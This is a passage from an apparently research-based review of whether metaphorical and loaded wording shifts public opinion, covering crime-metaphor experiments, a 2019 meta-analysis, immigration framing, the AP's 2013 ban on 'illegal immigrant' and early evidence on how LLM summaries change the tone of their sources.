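Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that they had changed only one word, and that metaphors in ordinary texts can be extended and repeated, which might have a larger effect. Reijnierse, Steen and two colleagues tested this in *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015). They wrote short news reports in which the mayor of Addison talked about crime, with zero to four sentences containing metaphors. One experiment, with 354 participants, used virus language such as "cure" and "symptom", and the other, with 361, used beast language such as "prey on". Participants rated the effectiveness of four enforcement and four reform policies, none of them neighbourhood watches, on a scale from 1 to 7.

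Neither experiment produced a significant effect. The abstract reports "limited support" for the hypothesis and suggests that framing effects may be subtler than researchers had assumed. *The value of deliberate metaphor* (Reijnierse, 2017), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives the average ratings. Ratings of the reform policies rose from 5.25 with no virus sentences to 5.52 with four, and ratings of the enforcement policies rose from 4.69 with no beast sentences to 5.13 with four. When the researchers took political affiliation into account, the beast result came closer to significance (p = .07).

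The researchers' main test may not have been sensitive enough. It checked for any difference among the five groups, whereas the hypothesis predicted a steady rise with each added sentence. A test for a steady rise, calculated from the published averages, gives p of about .02 for the beast texts and .09 for the virus texts. This result is more favourable to metaphor than the researchers' own conclusion, but the test was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves the same suspicion as the stepwise models. The study can't settle the original question because the beast and virus texts appeared in separate experiments and described different situations, with crime rising for one year in the beast texts and for ten years in the virus texts.

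In 2017 Thibodeau reanalysed the data from both Dutch papers and reported framing effects. He found no support for a rival prediction that people remember extended metaphors better. His reanalysis adds an argument to the dispute but no data from new participants.

### Why the same data support opposite conclusions

The results in this dispute have repeatedly depended on choices that a careful researcher could have made either way. Statisticians call this analytic flexibility. Steen and colleagues scored each person's top two policies, while Thibodeau and Boroditsky scored only the first. Steen's team excluded people who spent less than 5 or more than 60 seconds on the report, while Thibodeau and Boroditsky set the limits at 10 and 300 seconds. The researchers also had to decide how to classify neighbourhood watches, how to treat mixed answers, which background variables to include, and whether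 to use a one-tailed test.

Researchers acting in good faith can still get false positives when they have many analyses to choose from. If a metaphor has no effect, a single test fixed in advance will produce a false positive one time in 20. Four independent tests will produce at least one about 19% of the time. The analyses in this literature overlap, so the rate for any four of them would be lower, but the researchers could choose among far more than four. The problem is worst when the effect is small, because a single decision about the analysis can create, erase or reverse a gap of 5 points but not one of 30.

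The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data. None of the papers in this dispute describes such a plan. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had independent grounds for their recoding, since separate participants had rated the policies. But they wrote that access to the Dutch data had let them discover a new pattern and follow it up, so they seem to have noticed the pattern in responses to the neighbourhood-watch option before they surveyed people about that option.

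### How large an effect is left?

If we accept the new coding, the best estimates from the 2015 reply are a gap of 4.5 points among the 876 people who chose from five policies and 7.6 points among the 521 who chose from two. Their average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is about 5.5 points, with a margin of error of 5. This is probably somewhat high, because the researchers adopted the coding after seeing some of the data, and because the estimate omits the people in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment who read the plain version of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the effect at 5 to 7 points, well below the 18 points found in 2011 and the 11 found in 2013.

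Most of these studies are consistent with an effect of about 5 points. If the effect is that size, the early experiments overestimated it, as small studies with significant results tend to do, and Steen and colleagues' first three experiments had little chance of finding it. An effect of zero is possible but fits the results less well, because most of the differences are in the predicted direction once neighbourhood watches are counted as reform or removed from the list. The choice between the two currently depends on how much one trusts that recoding.

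There appears to be no large, preregistered direct replication that could settle the question. Such a study would need about 1,400 readers per metaphor to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 35% and 30%. Before running it, the researchers would have to survey people about the policies, settle the coding, and commit to a simple comparison of the two groups. Paying participants $1 each, as both teams did on Mechanical Turk, would cost about $2,800.

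## How large is the effect across issues, and when does it vanish or reverse?

The crime experiments suggest a gap of roughly 5 percentage points between the beast and virus metaphors, but they cover a single issue and most of them lack a neutral text. A 2019 meta-analysis covers more political issues and includes only experiments that compared a metaphorical frame with a non-metaphorical version. It pooled 91 such experiments from journals, books, dissertations and conference papers from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants in total. On average, the metaphorical frames moved answers in the direction they implied by a Cohen's d of 0.11. For frames that consisted of a few metaphorical words, the effect was only 0.04.

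### From d to percentage points

To see what a d of 0.04 means for a vote, imagine opinions on a measure as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, where everyone above some threshold supports the measure. If support is exactly 50%, the threshold sits in the middle, where the curve is about 0.4 high. Sliding the whole curve a small distance d to the right then carries about 0.4 × d of the population over the threshold. For a d of 0.04 that is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. (For larger values the curve bends, and the exact answer is slightly lower than this rule gives.)

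| Type of frame and what the studies measured | Studies | d | 95% interval | Shift near 50% support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All frames, all outcomes | 91 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 4.4 points |
| Word-level, all outcomes | 55 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 1.6 points |
| Word-level, beliefs | 16 | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 11 points |
| Word-level, attitudes | 44 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 | 1.2 points |
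| Concept-level, all outcomes | 36 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 9 points |
| Concept-level, beliefs | 7 | 0.33 | 0.04 to 0.62 | 13 points |
| Concept-level, attitudes | 35 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 8 points |

These shifts are the largest each d can produce, because the normal curve is highest in the middle. If 80% of people already support a measure, a d of 0.04 adds about 1.1 percentage points, and at 90% it adds about 0.7. The conversion also assumes that a metaphor moves everybody equally, which probably isn't true.

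An 80% chance of detecting an effect this small (d = 0.04) requires about 9,800 readers per version, but the average word-level study had 366 participants in total. If the average estimate is right, most studies should find no significant effect, and those that do should mostly overestimate its size. This applies to nearly every experiment in the rest of this section.

The 91 results behind the average also varied widely, and the researchers estimated that about 69% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They counted a result as negative when a frame moved opinion in the opposite direction from the one intended, so an average near zero could include both metaphors that work and metaphors that backfire.

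Ahrens and colleagues note that two other meta-analyses, by Sopory and Dillard (2002) and Van Stee (2018), covered a broader range of subjects and also found metaphors slightly more persuasive than literal wording.

### Why the beast and the virus are missing

The researchers excluded the 2011 crime experiments because none had a non-metaphorical version of the report. They included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues, which had one.

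An experiment that compares two metaphors only with each other can find a gap larger than the effect of either one. Suppose 50% of people who read a plain report favour enforcement, the beast metaphor raises that to 53%, and the virus metaphor lowers it to 47%. The experiment will find a gap of 6 points, although neither metaphor changed support by more than 3. Two word-level effects of average size, in opposite directions, would produce a gap of 3.2 points. A gap of that size is well within the margin of error of the crime results, so the two bodies of evidence don't really conflict.

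The larger gap would matter for AI text only if a summary replaced a metaphor with its opposite, or if two competing chatbots consistently used different metaphors.

### A few words against a whole account

The concept-level effect is more than five times the word-level effect. The researchers lean toward the view that deeper metaphors persuade better. They suggest that metaphor makes up more of a concept-level frame and so prompts more metaphorical reasoning.

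But the way they chose these studies doesn't support that conclusion.

 

They looked up each frame's name in a dictionary and counted the frame as metaphorical if the name had a more concrete basic meaning than the political topic. The "game frame" and the "conflict frame" qualified, and so did the "view frame", because a view is literally what someone sees from a particular spot. The "ethical frame" and the "issue frame" did not. The test shows that political scientists gave a frame a metaphorical name, but not whether readers thought of a sport or a fight.

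Like the two reports on the senator's childcare plan, these texts tend to differ in content. Someone who becomes more cynical after reading that a politician backed a policy to win votes has learned about the politician's motives, and would have learned the same thing without a metaphor. The outcomes differ too, since studies of the strategy frame typically test whether readers think worse of politics or the news, rather than whether they change their minds about an issue such as a tax.

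The 9-point effect is decent evidence that the way a writer organises a political story affects readers. It provides little evidence about metaphor, and it doesn't measure how much a metaphor changes policy support.

### Are the averages too high?

If researchers don't publish disappointing findings, an average of the published studies will overstate the effect. The 2019 team checked for this in several ways, with mixed results.

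Two tests found that smaller studies reported larger effects, as would be expected if small studies with null results were missing. A third method, trim and fill, estimates how many studies are missing and what the average would be with them included. It estimated that one was missing, and adding it left d at 0.11. Studies in journals averaged 0.13, while those in dissertations, conference papers and a book averaged 0.05, although a difference that large could be chance (p = .07). The significant results included many very low p-values. Researchers who tinker with an analysis until the result is significant tend to produce p-values just under .05, so this pattern is evidence against widespread tinkering.

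The last check makes it unlikely that the whole literature is noise, but the average effect could still be exaggerated. All of these checks pooled word-level and concept-level frames. The interval for word-level frames starts at 0.01, so even mild publication bias could account for most of that effect.

### Beliefs move more than preferences

Word-level metaphors moved beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem and how threatening it is, by 0.27. They moved attitudes, such as policy preferences and political cynicism, by 0.03. Too few studies measured policy preferences to calculate a separate figure, so 0.03 is the closest available estimate of a metaphorical word's effect on the policies people want.

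*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, describes an experiment by the psychologists Robins and Mayer in which metaphors changed people's beliefs about a labour strike. People who read about the strike as a war were more inclined to think that violence and property damage were inevitable, while those who read about it as a dance were more inclined to think that both sides would end up satisfied. Neither belief settles whether the government should restrict strikes. To decide that, readers also need values and some idea of what the law would do, which the metaphor doesn't provide.

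The difference between the effect on beliefs (0.27) and the effect on attitudes (0.03) is statistically significant, but the belief estimate comes from 16 studies and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.48. The studies that measured beliefs may also have covered different issues and used stronger metaphors than those that measured attitudes.

Only ten studies measured behavioural intentions, such as planning to vote. Their average effect was 0.10, the same as the average for attitudes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The researchers report this as no effect, which is too strong a conclusion. For concept-level frames, the interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.51, so the effect could be substantial.

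#### Fraud as an enemy

In *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages*, Liu and Chen (2023) tested beliefs and policy support in the same experiments. They showed people in China a social media post that described loan fraud as an enemy, a virus or an issue. In the first experiment, with 470 participants, the post repeated the metaphor throughout. In the second, with 482, the post was about a third as long and used a single metaphorical word.

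Neither metaphor affected how high a priority people thought the government should give to curbing loan fraud. There was little room for an effect, since the average answers were 9.9 and 9.3 on a scale that ended at 11. The question was also a poor test of the metaphors' entailments. Enemies and viruses both require urgent action, so the metaphors gave people no reason to disagree about priority, and people weren't asked to choose between responses such as harsher sentences and public education.

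One belief did shift in the second experiment. People with no experience of fraud, either their own or that of someone close to them, rated its severity at 9.10 when the post called it an enemy and 8.41 when it called it an issue (d of nearly 0.4). But Liu and Chen measured five outcomes in each experiment, and their test of whether the metaphor affected inexperienced people differently was not significant (p = .07). The result is consistent with the pattern in the meta-analysis but is weak additional evidence for it.

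#### Climate change as a war

Flusberg and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, including some of their own on climate change, war metaphors made issues seem more urgent. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, adapted a text from one of those experiments to test whether it would win over Republicans. They recruited 63 Democrats and 63 Republicans and measured their support for climate action, on a scale from 7 to 42, before and after they read the text.

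Support rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among people who read about a war against climate change and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among those whose text called it an issue. The net gain was about 0.95 points (d ≈ 0.09, p ≈ .065). Nearly all of the gain came from Democrats. Republicans became more afraid after reading the war text, but their support barely changed.

We can't conclude that the metaphor changed what Republicans felt but not their preferences. The war version also had exclamation marks, a 2025 target date and a warning about "the next few years", all of which the researchers had removed from the other version. A deadline can frighten people without a metaphor. The two groups' fear after reading also didn't differ significantly (p = .41).

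### Swarms and invasions

Several experiments have found no increase in hostility to immigration when immigrants are called a swarm or an invading army, although the standard account predicts one.

*When Figurative Frames Decrease Political Persuasion* (Boeynaems, Burgers and Konijn, 2021) reports two experiments, with 411 and 407 participants, on anti-immigration statements containing metaphor, hyperbole or both. Voters in general found these statements more intense and emotive than plain ones, and the added intensity made the statements less persuasive. Supporters of right-wing populist parties didn't respond to the wording either way. *Attractive or repellent?*, an experiment on Dutch voters for such parties, varied metaphor and hyperbole separately and also found that figurative language didn't influence them as expected, presumably because they already agreed with the message.

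In *Animals vs. Armies*, Hart gave 170 British participants one of three versions of a short news report, which described immigrants as "swarming" into the country like a plague, "marching" in like an army, or simply coming in. Participants then rated eight statements from 1 to 9. Some statements fit the animal and disease metaphor, such as one about putting immigrants in quarantine, and others fit the army metaphor, such as one about using the military to defend borders.

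The choice of metaphor did not affect which statements people endorsed. Readers of the plague version did not favor quarantine over soldiers any more than other readers did. The prediction that they would is similar to the one about beasts and prisons, and it failed here even though the headline and paragraph contained seven metaphorical expressions.

Hart also reports that the metaphors backfired. Agreement with the hostile statements averaged 4.09 after the metaphors and 4.53 after the literal text. The evidence is weak because Hart counted any p-value below .10 as significant, and the result meets that threshold only on a one-tailed test, even though Hart had predicted a difference in the opposite direction. The usual two-tailed test gives a p-value of about .17.

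The better evidence is what participants said had influenced them. About 22% of those who read a metaphorical version mentioned its negative language, compared with one of the 58 people who read the literal version. One participant wrote that the article's aggressive tone "made me more sympathetic" to the immigrants. People apparently notice a metaphor when it is offensive enough, which gives them a chance to reject it.

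Hart cites a conflicting result from an American experiment by the political scientist Stephen Utych, in which a text describing illegal immigration as a disease and a poison increased disgust, anger and negative attitudes to immigration. The two studies differed in country, sample and wording, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

Hart suggests that critics should worry more about milder, familiar metaphors, which don't alarm readers in the same way, but Hart's experiment didn't test any, and the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect them to have much effect. Milder metaphors would also be the more relevant concern for AI systems, since a mainstream chatbot is unlikely to call migrants a swarm unprompted.

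### Does a fresh metaphor work better?

A familiar metaphor may be too worn to affect anybody, so one might expect a new one to do more. Ahrens and colleagues tested this with their opinion piece urging the United Nations to intervene between two invented countries. The second and third experiments used a shorter text than the first, and the third was a preregistered repeat of the second. These are average levels of agreement with sending troops, from 1 to 7:

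| Experiment | Participants | Familiar metaphors | Fresh metaphors | Literal wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 331 | 5.65 | 5.36 | 5.27 |
| 2 | 301 | 5.47 | 5.59 | 5.61 |
| 3 | 608 | 5.38 | 4.89 | 5.36 |

The first two experiments found no significant effect on policy support. In the third, fresh metaphors reduced agreement by 0.47 points compared with literal wording (d of about 0.36). The third experiment deserves the most weight because it was the largest and most careful, but the same text had no such effect in the second. There was also no significant difference in answers to separate questions about whether the intervention would be good for the United States.

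The researchers also report that fresh metaphors increased support indirectly: readers found them more novel, those who saw more novelty tended to like the text more, and those who liked it more tended to agree with it. In the third experiment, this indirect effect raised support for sending troops by 0.05 points, but readers of fresh metaphors were 0.47 points less in favour overall, so a campaign that considered only the indirect effect would choose the less effective version.

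### Firm opinions and repeated metaphors

Most researchers in this field expect metaphors to work best on people who haven't made up their minds. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which describing a corporate bankruptcy as a car crash led people to blame the chief executive more, but the effect was smaller among those who felt confident they understood bankruptcies. The weaker response of Republicans in the crime experiments would also fit this expectation.

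In Hart's study, people with weak feelings about immigration were no more responsive to the metaphors than people with strong ones, but with only 170 participants divided into nine groups, the study could have missed a difference. The 2019 meta-analysis couldn't determine whether the effect depends on people's political preferences or knowledge, because too few studies had recorded them.

Metaphors are expected to matter most on obscure issues, and internet regulation is plausibly one of them. The 2017 review by Boeynaems and colleagues describes two experiments by Todd Hartman on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't favour some traffic over other traffic. He likened charging for faster data to putting tollbooths on the internet. The first experiment found no direct effect on policy attitudes. The second, which added another non-metaphorical version for comparison,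 found one in the expected direction.

Repeating a metaphor within a text doesn't reliably strengthen its effect. Ahrens and colleagues nearly doubled the share of metaphorical wording between their first and second experiments, from 6.9% to 13.4%, but policy support didn't change. In the fraud experiments, only the single metaphorical word affected perceived severity, while the post full of enemy and weapon metaphors had no effect. Liu and Chen suggest that the longer post described the fraud in enough detail to make it seem serious with or without the metaphors. Reijnierse and colleagues' experiments on extended crime metaphors were inconclusive, and the most heavily metaphorical immigration texts have shifted readers' opinions in both directions.

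That is some evidence against the idea that experiments find small effects only because they use so few metaphorical words. These experiments didn't test the effect of repetition over weeks or months.

### What discourse analysts claim

These numbers may seem low to linguists, because discourse analysts often describe large consequences from metaphors in real speeches, laws and newspapers. The 2017 review compared 45 such discourse studies with 64 studies, nearly all experiments, that recorded how people responded to metaphors. All 45 discourse studies reported an effect, while 15 of the other 64 looked for a direct effect and found none.

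As examples, the reviewers cite discourse analysts' reports that the "war on terror" created pervasive fear and limited people's freedom, that the phrase "anchor baby" reinforced a negative stereotype of immigrants, and that calling social and political opponents parasites had devastating historical consequences.

The contrast comes partly from the choice of material and partly from the method. Discourse analysts picked real, bitter conflicts and extreme language, while experimenters often used invented places or low-stakes subjects such as tree planting. Discourse analysts also start with something that happened, find the metaphors that accompanied it, and connect the two. As the reviewers point out, a study designed like this will always find an effect. It has no comparison country that fought the same campaign against terrorism without the metaphor, so it can't separate the metaphor's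 effect from the effects of the attacks, the politicians and the laws.

Experiments can isolate a metaphor's effect, but they usually show the metaphor once, to someone with no stake in the outcome, and ask a question a minute later. A small effect under those conditions counts against the claim that a journalist or a chatbot can change a large share of readers' minds about policy by picking a vivid word, but it doesn't refute the claim that years of propaganda calling people parasites made persecution easier.

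## Does wording move opinion outside the laboratory?

In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to American newspapers and broadcasters, banned the term "illegal immigrant". The World's *The Associated Press Scraps Term* (2013) quotes the new rule for journalists: "use illegal only to refer to an action, not a person". They could still write that someone was living in the country illegally. Some newspapers ran far more AP stories than others, so some Americans saw a bigger change in wording than others did. An economist later compared how their opinions changed.

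"Illegal immigrant" is a contested label, not a metaphor, so this case can't show how a metaphor affects opinion. It is still the closest real example of one supplier changing a loaded phrase in many outlets at once.

### From the agency to the newspapers

In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova (2023) had to measure how much each outlet relied on the Associated Press (AP). Bylines understate this reliance because many outlets print AP text without crediting it. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, she therefore also compared articles that mentioned immigrants with the previous day's AP dispatches, and counted an article as copied if more than half of the text she had for it matched. Even when an opening paragraph was at least 90% identical to a dispatch, the outlet credited the AP no more than 60% of the time.

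She then tracked how many of the articles that mentioned immigrants used the banned term. Across all print and online outlets, the share fell from 24.7% before the ban to 13.5% after it. The ban can't explain that whole decline, since other newsrooms were dropping the term for their own reasons. The extra fall in outlets that relied heavily on the AP is better evidence of the ban's effect. Outlets above the median in reliance cut their use by 7.2 percentage points more than the others, about 29% of the pre-ban average. The working paper, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2020), reported a similar 28%. Among daily print newspapers, the extra fall was smaller, at 4.5 points, or about 15% of their pre-ban average.

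In those daily papers, nearly all of the extra fall came from AP articles. The papers' own reporting changed no more than that of papers that used little AP copy. The most conservative quarter of newspapers also printed the new wording in AP stories, with no significant change in what their own reporters wrote. Editors mostly seem to have accepted the AP's wording in its articles without adopting it themselves.

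### What happened to opinion

To measure opinions, Djourelova used a national survey of about 192,000 respondents in 2,143 counties. She scored each county's reliance on the AP by the newspapers people there read, weighted by circulation. The main result, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *The power of word choice* (2023), is that after the ban, support for increasing border security was 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of AP reliance, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. The 0.8-point difference is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

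The published coefficients also allow a comparison by year. The figures below show how support for border security differed in a county one standard deviation higher in AP reliance, relative to the same difference in 2012:

| Survey year | Difference in support |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | −0.3 points |
| 2011 | −0.3 points |
| 2012 | 0 (baseline) |
| 2013 | −0.3 points |
| 2014 | −1.2 points |
| 2016 | −0.8 points |
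| 2017 | −1.4 points |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.6 to 1 point, so only the last three are distinguishable from zero. The 2014 result is probably the most useful because it came before Donald Trump's presidential campaign made immigration a much bigger issue. By 2016 and 2017, counties had more reasons to diverge.

The change was larger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, and the working paper found that it came mainly from frequent newspaper readers. We'd expect roughly this pattern if the reading caused the change, since people with firm politics or immigrant neighbours have more than a newspaper's vocabulary to base their views on. Support also fell for fining employers, for letting police question suspected unauthorised immigrants and for denying them public services. But views on granting legal status didn't shift significantly in any survey year, which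 is odd because that policy is the most closely related to the label.

Djourelova found no effect on nine other opinions, including views on abortion, gay marriage, health care and taxes. If AP-reliant counties had become more liberal for some other reason, at least some of those opinions should have shifted too. She also detected no effect on votes.

### What could break the comparison

The study assumes that, without the ban, opinion in counties with high and low AP reliance would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The two groups of counties can start with different opinions, and national events can change opinion in both, as long as those events don't change it more in one group than the other.

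That last condition may not hold here, because the Senate took up a major immigration bill in the same month. Nonprofit Quarterly's *AP Stylebook under Fire for Rejecting Term Illegal Immigrant* reported that some critics accused the agency of trying to influence the debate. If people in AP-reliant counties reacted to the bill differently from people elsewhere, the study's estimate would wrongly include that difference as an effect of the wording.

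Several checks make this less likely. The two groups of counties weren't drifting apart significantly before the ban. When Djourelova compared counties only with others in the same state or the same television market, the effect on an index of all the immigration questions barely changed. When she replaced reliance on the AP with reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that hadn't made the same abrupt change, the effect disappeared.

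The AP might also have changed its immigration coverage in other ways at the same time. Djourelova found no such change in the amount of coverage, its tone or its resemblance to either party's language once she had removed the banned term and its substitutes. But her index of party language could have missed a subtle change. When she tested it on members of Congress, whose ideology is known, only 25% to 29% of the variation in the index reflected ideology.

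The estimate is biased downwards because the contrast between papers that relied on the AP and papers that didn't was weakened from both sides. CJR's *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ or something else?* (2014) reported that the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and USA Today dropped the term within weeks of the AP. The term also kept slipping into AP copy, in what a spokesman called "lapses from AP style".

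I

The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction.

Djourelova estimates that each 1-point fall in the share of local articles using the term lowered support for border security by 0.45 points. The share in respondents' local newspapers fell by almost 16 points, which would imply a 7-point drop in support from this one term, although only about 54% of respondents reported reading a newspaper. The most likely explanation is that the estimate also reflects wording changes in other media, because broadcasters use AP copy too. The 0.8-point comparison between counties is therefore safer to rely on than the effect per article.

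Two other results should lower our confidence somewhat. Splitting counties at the median of AP reliance gives a difference of about 0.8 points, but with a p-value between .05 and .10. Once Djourelova controlled for differences between counties and years, local use of the term had practically no correlation with opinion. This doesn't refute the study, because a true correlation could be hidden by errors in measuring what people read or by newspapers choosing their words to suit their readers. But it means the finding depends entirely on the comparison by AP reliance.

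### A softer label, or a missing fact?

After the ban, the term disappeared from AP stories largely because journalists stopped mentioning legal status directly, according to the American Economic Association. In the newspaper data, too, the AP's approved phrases, such as "living in the country illegally", made up for only about a fifth of the lost uses.

The change in opinion may not be purely a framing effect, because some readers lost a piece of information. A story about "immigrants" who want driving licences reads differently when it calls them "illegal immigrants", partly because the reader learns from "illegal" that they have no right to be in the country.

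The survey experiments that Djourelova collected suggest that omitting the adjective before "immigrants" matters a lot. Rucker and two colleagues found that changing "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants" made answers about 9% less negative or restrictive, while dropping the adjective altogether made them 29% less so. Experiments that only swapped labels had mixed results. The Journalist's Resource describes one that interchanged "illegal", "undocumented" and "unauthorized" in survey questions, which Djourelova lists as finding no effect. The same experiment found a much larger difference when it described a policy as an "opportunity to become citizen" instead of "amnesty".

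This makes it risky to apply the 0.8-point figure to metaphors. A story that calls crime a beast still includes the crime figures, whereas the AP's change often removed information about legal status. An AI summary that drops a fact therefore resembles the AP case more closely than one that adds a metaphor.

### Did the change spread to other counties?

People also hear about politics from friends who read different newspapers. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, used the AP ban to test whether a change of opinion in one place spreads to others. Attitudes to immigration also became more favourable in areas with more Facebook connections to the counties that the ban affected most. The effect was stronger among people who used social media for political information, and further results suggested that it probably spread through changes in their contacts'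 attitudes.

If that is right, Djourelova's figure underestimates the total effect, because some opinion change spread to the counties she used for comparison. A laboratory experiment misses this spread because its participants answer alone and then leave. But Firsin's study doesn't independently confirm that the ban changed minds, because it uses the same event and needs a similar assumption about parallel trends. Counties with many Facebook ties may also resemble each other in ways that affect opinion.

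### One exposure in a laboratory, years of exposure outside

Outside the laboratory, a frame's effect has time to fade, the same frame may come back, and other people use different ones.

Because persuasive effects fade, laboratory estimates overstate how much a message will still influence opinion a month later, by an amount that depends on the message. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing and volume of about $2 million of advertising for a state governor and polled roughly 1,000 voters a day. The ads had strong but brief effects on voting preferences. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found that opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a 7-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month.

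Op-eds give readers arguments they can remember and reuse. A metaphorical word adds no new argument, so its effect may fade more like an ad's than an op-ed's, but that is a guess.

Repetition could make laboratory estimates too low, but by how much depends heavily on what we assume. Suppose a metaphorical word raises support by 1.6 percentage points, the average from the meta-analysis, and half the effect disappears every week. Four weeks after a single exposure, 0.1 points are left. If someone sees the word once a week and each exposure adds its full effect, the total climbs to about 3.2 points just after each reading. With daily exposure, it would reach 17 points. That isn't believable for a single word, so later exposures must add much less than the first, or the effect must fade much faster.

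The experimental evidence also suggests that repetition has a limited effect. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Chong and Druckman tested frames about urban growth and an extremist group's right to rally, and found that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. In a later experiment with 1,324 participants, repeating a frame didn't systematically strengthen its effect. The AP case is compatible with this. The counties still differed four years after the ban, but readers had kept encountering the new wording, so we can't tell whether repetition strengthened the effect or only kept it from fading.

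Experiments might also underestimate a frame's effect because participants have often seen it many times already. An American who reads "illegal immigrant" in a survey has probably seen the phrase in hundreds of news stories, and the experiment measures only what one more reading adds. Earlier exposure may already have produced most of the effect of a familiar metaphor, such as crime as a beast, but it can't have done so for a new one.

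### When frames compete

Most experiments also show each participant only one side, which tends to make the estimates too high. For example, if three-quarters of the texts a person reads describe the economy as a storm and the rest describe it as a patient, and the two metaphors push opinion equally hard in opposite directions, the net effect is half what it would be if every text used the storm metaphor.

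In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them at the same time. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought the information through more deliberately held on to their earlier opinion instead. So a balanced supply of frames over a year doesn't guarantee a balanced result on the day of a vote. If people consult a chatbot just before they decide, its frame has an advantage over one they read in a newspaper a month earlier.

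The AP data are only a weak test of whether competition between newspapers changes the effect. The estimated effect was about 0.9 points in counties with one major newspaper and 0.7 in counties with two or more, but the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero or an effect larger than the first. A second newspaper also may not offer different wording, since both may print the same AP story.

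### How an AI supplier would differ from a news agency

A company whose model drafts or summarises news for many outlets would be in a similar position to the AP. Editors could publish the model's wording unchanged and uncredited, even at outlets whose own journalists would have chosen other words. If two newspapers used the same model, a reader comparing them would find less difference in wording than they might expect from separate papers.

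An AI supplier could provide a much larger share of an outlet's text than the AP did. In the average outlet, only 2.3% of articles mentioning immigrants came from the AP, and in daily print newspapers the share was 4%. A model that wrote a third of an outlet's summaries would determine far more of its wording, although the effect on opinion wouldn't necessarily grow in proportion.

The AP also announced its rule, so critics could argue about it the same week. An update can change a model's wording without anyone announcing that it does, and perhaps without the developer noticing. Every AP subscriber receives the same dispatch, but a chatbot words its answers differently for different users, partly in response to how they ask. This variation could weaken a metaphor's effect, or it could give each user more of the metaphor they already prefer.

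Djourelova could estimate an effect only because the wording changed on a known date and newspapers differed in how much AP copy they used. A similar study of an AI supplier would need the date the model's wording changed and records of who used the model before then. If nearly everyone used the same model to the same extent, researchers would have no comparison group and would find it very hard to trace even a large shift in opinion to the wording.

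## What do AI systems do with metaphors and frames when they summarise, comment and answer?

An AI summary can alter a metaphor without getting a single fact wrong. Suppose a newspaper reports that car thefts in a city rose from 5,000 to 5,600 last year, and that the sheriff called the thieves "a pack of wolves" and asked for 40 more officers. A summary could treat the wolves in at least four ways:

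| The metaphor is | Summary |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | Car thefts rose 12%. The sheriff, who called the thieves "a pack of wolves", wants 40 more officers. |
| Dropped | Car thefts rose 12%. The sheriff wants 40 more officers. |
| Replaced | Amid an epidemic of car theft, up 12%, the sheriff wants 40 more officers. |
| Stripped of its speaker | A pack of wolves is preying on the city's drivers. Car thefts rose 12%, and the sheriff wants 40 more officers. |

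The third version changes what the metaphor implies should be done, since people hunt wolves but contain epidemics. The fourth presents the sheriff's opinion as part of the news. Someone who distrusts the sheriff has a reason to discount the first version but not the fourth.

Nobody appears to have counted how often AI summaries do each of these things. Researchers have measured tone, political slant and emotion instead, and those results offer some clues about metaphor.

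### Does a summary keep the tone of its source?

The usual way to look for a frame shift is to classify a text, classify its summary by the same rules, and count how often the two labels differ. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, did this with 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Four models wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every text positive, neutral or negative. These are the shares of summaries whose label differed from the source's:

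| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The rates of about 15% for most models and 34.5% for one small model are for product reviews. For news, the rates were 22% to 26%. The paper's headline figure of 21.86% is the average of all eight rates, so it isn't the rate for either reviews or news.

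In the news interviews, most of the changes were between neutral and negative. With every model, somewhat more summaries moved from negative to neutral (8.9–13.1%, depending on the model) than from neutral to negative (7.3–8.6%).

Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. If a classifier mislabels one text in ten, and its errors on a source and its summary are independent, it will give different labels to about 18% of pairs with the same tone. All four models are also several generations old, and three are small.

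For metaphors, the bigger problem is that the labels measure sentiment, so they can miss a change of metaphor. Alessa and colleagues treat a change of label as a change of framing, so if an article called crime a beast and the summary called it a virus, the framing would count as unchanged because both metaphors are negative. The four car-theft summaries would probably all get the same label too.

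### What browsers do to the news

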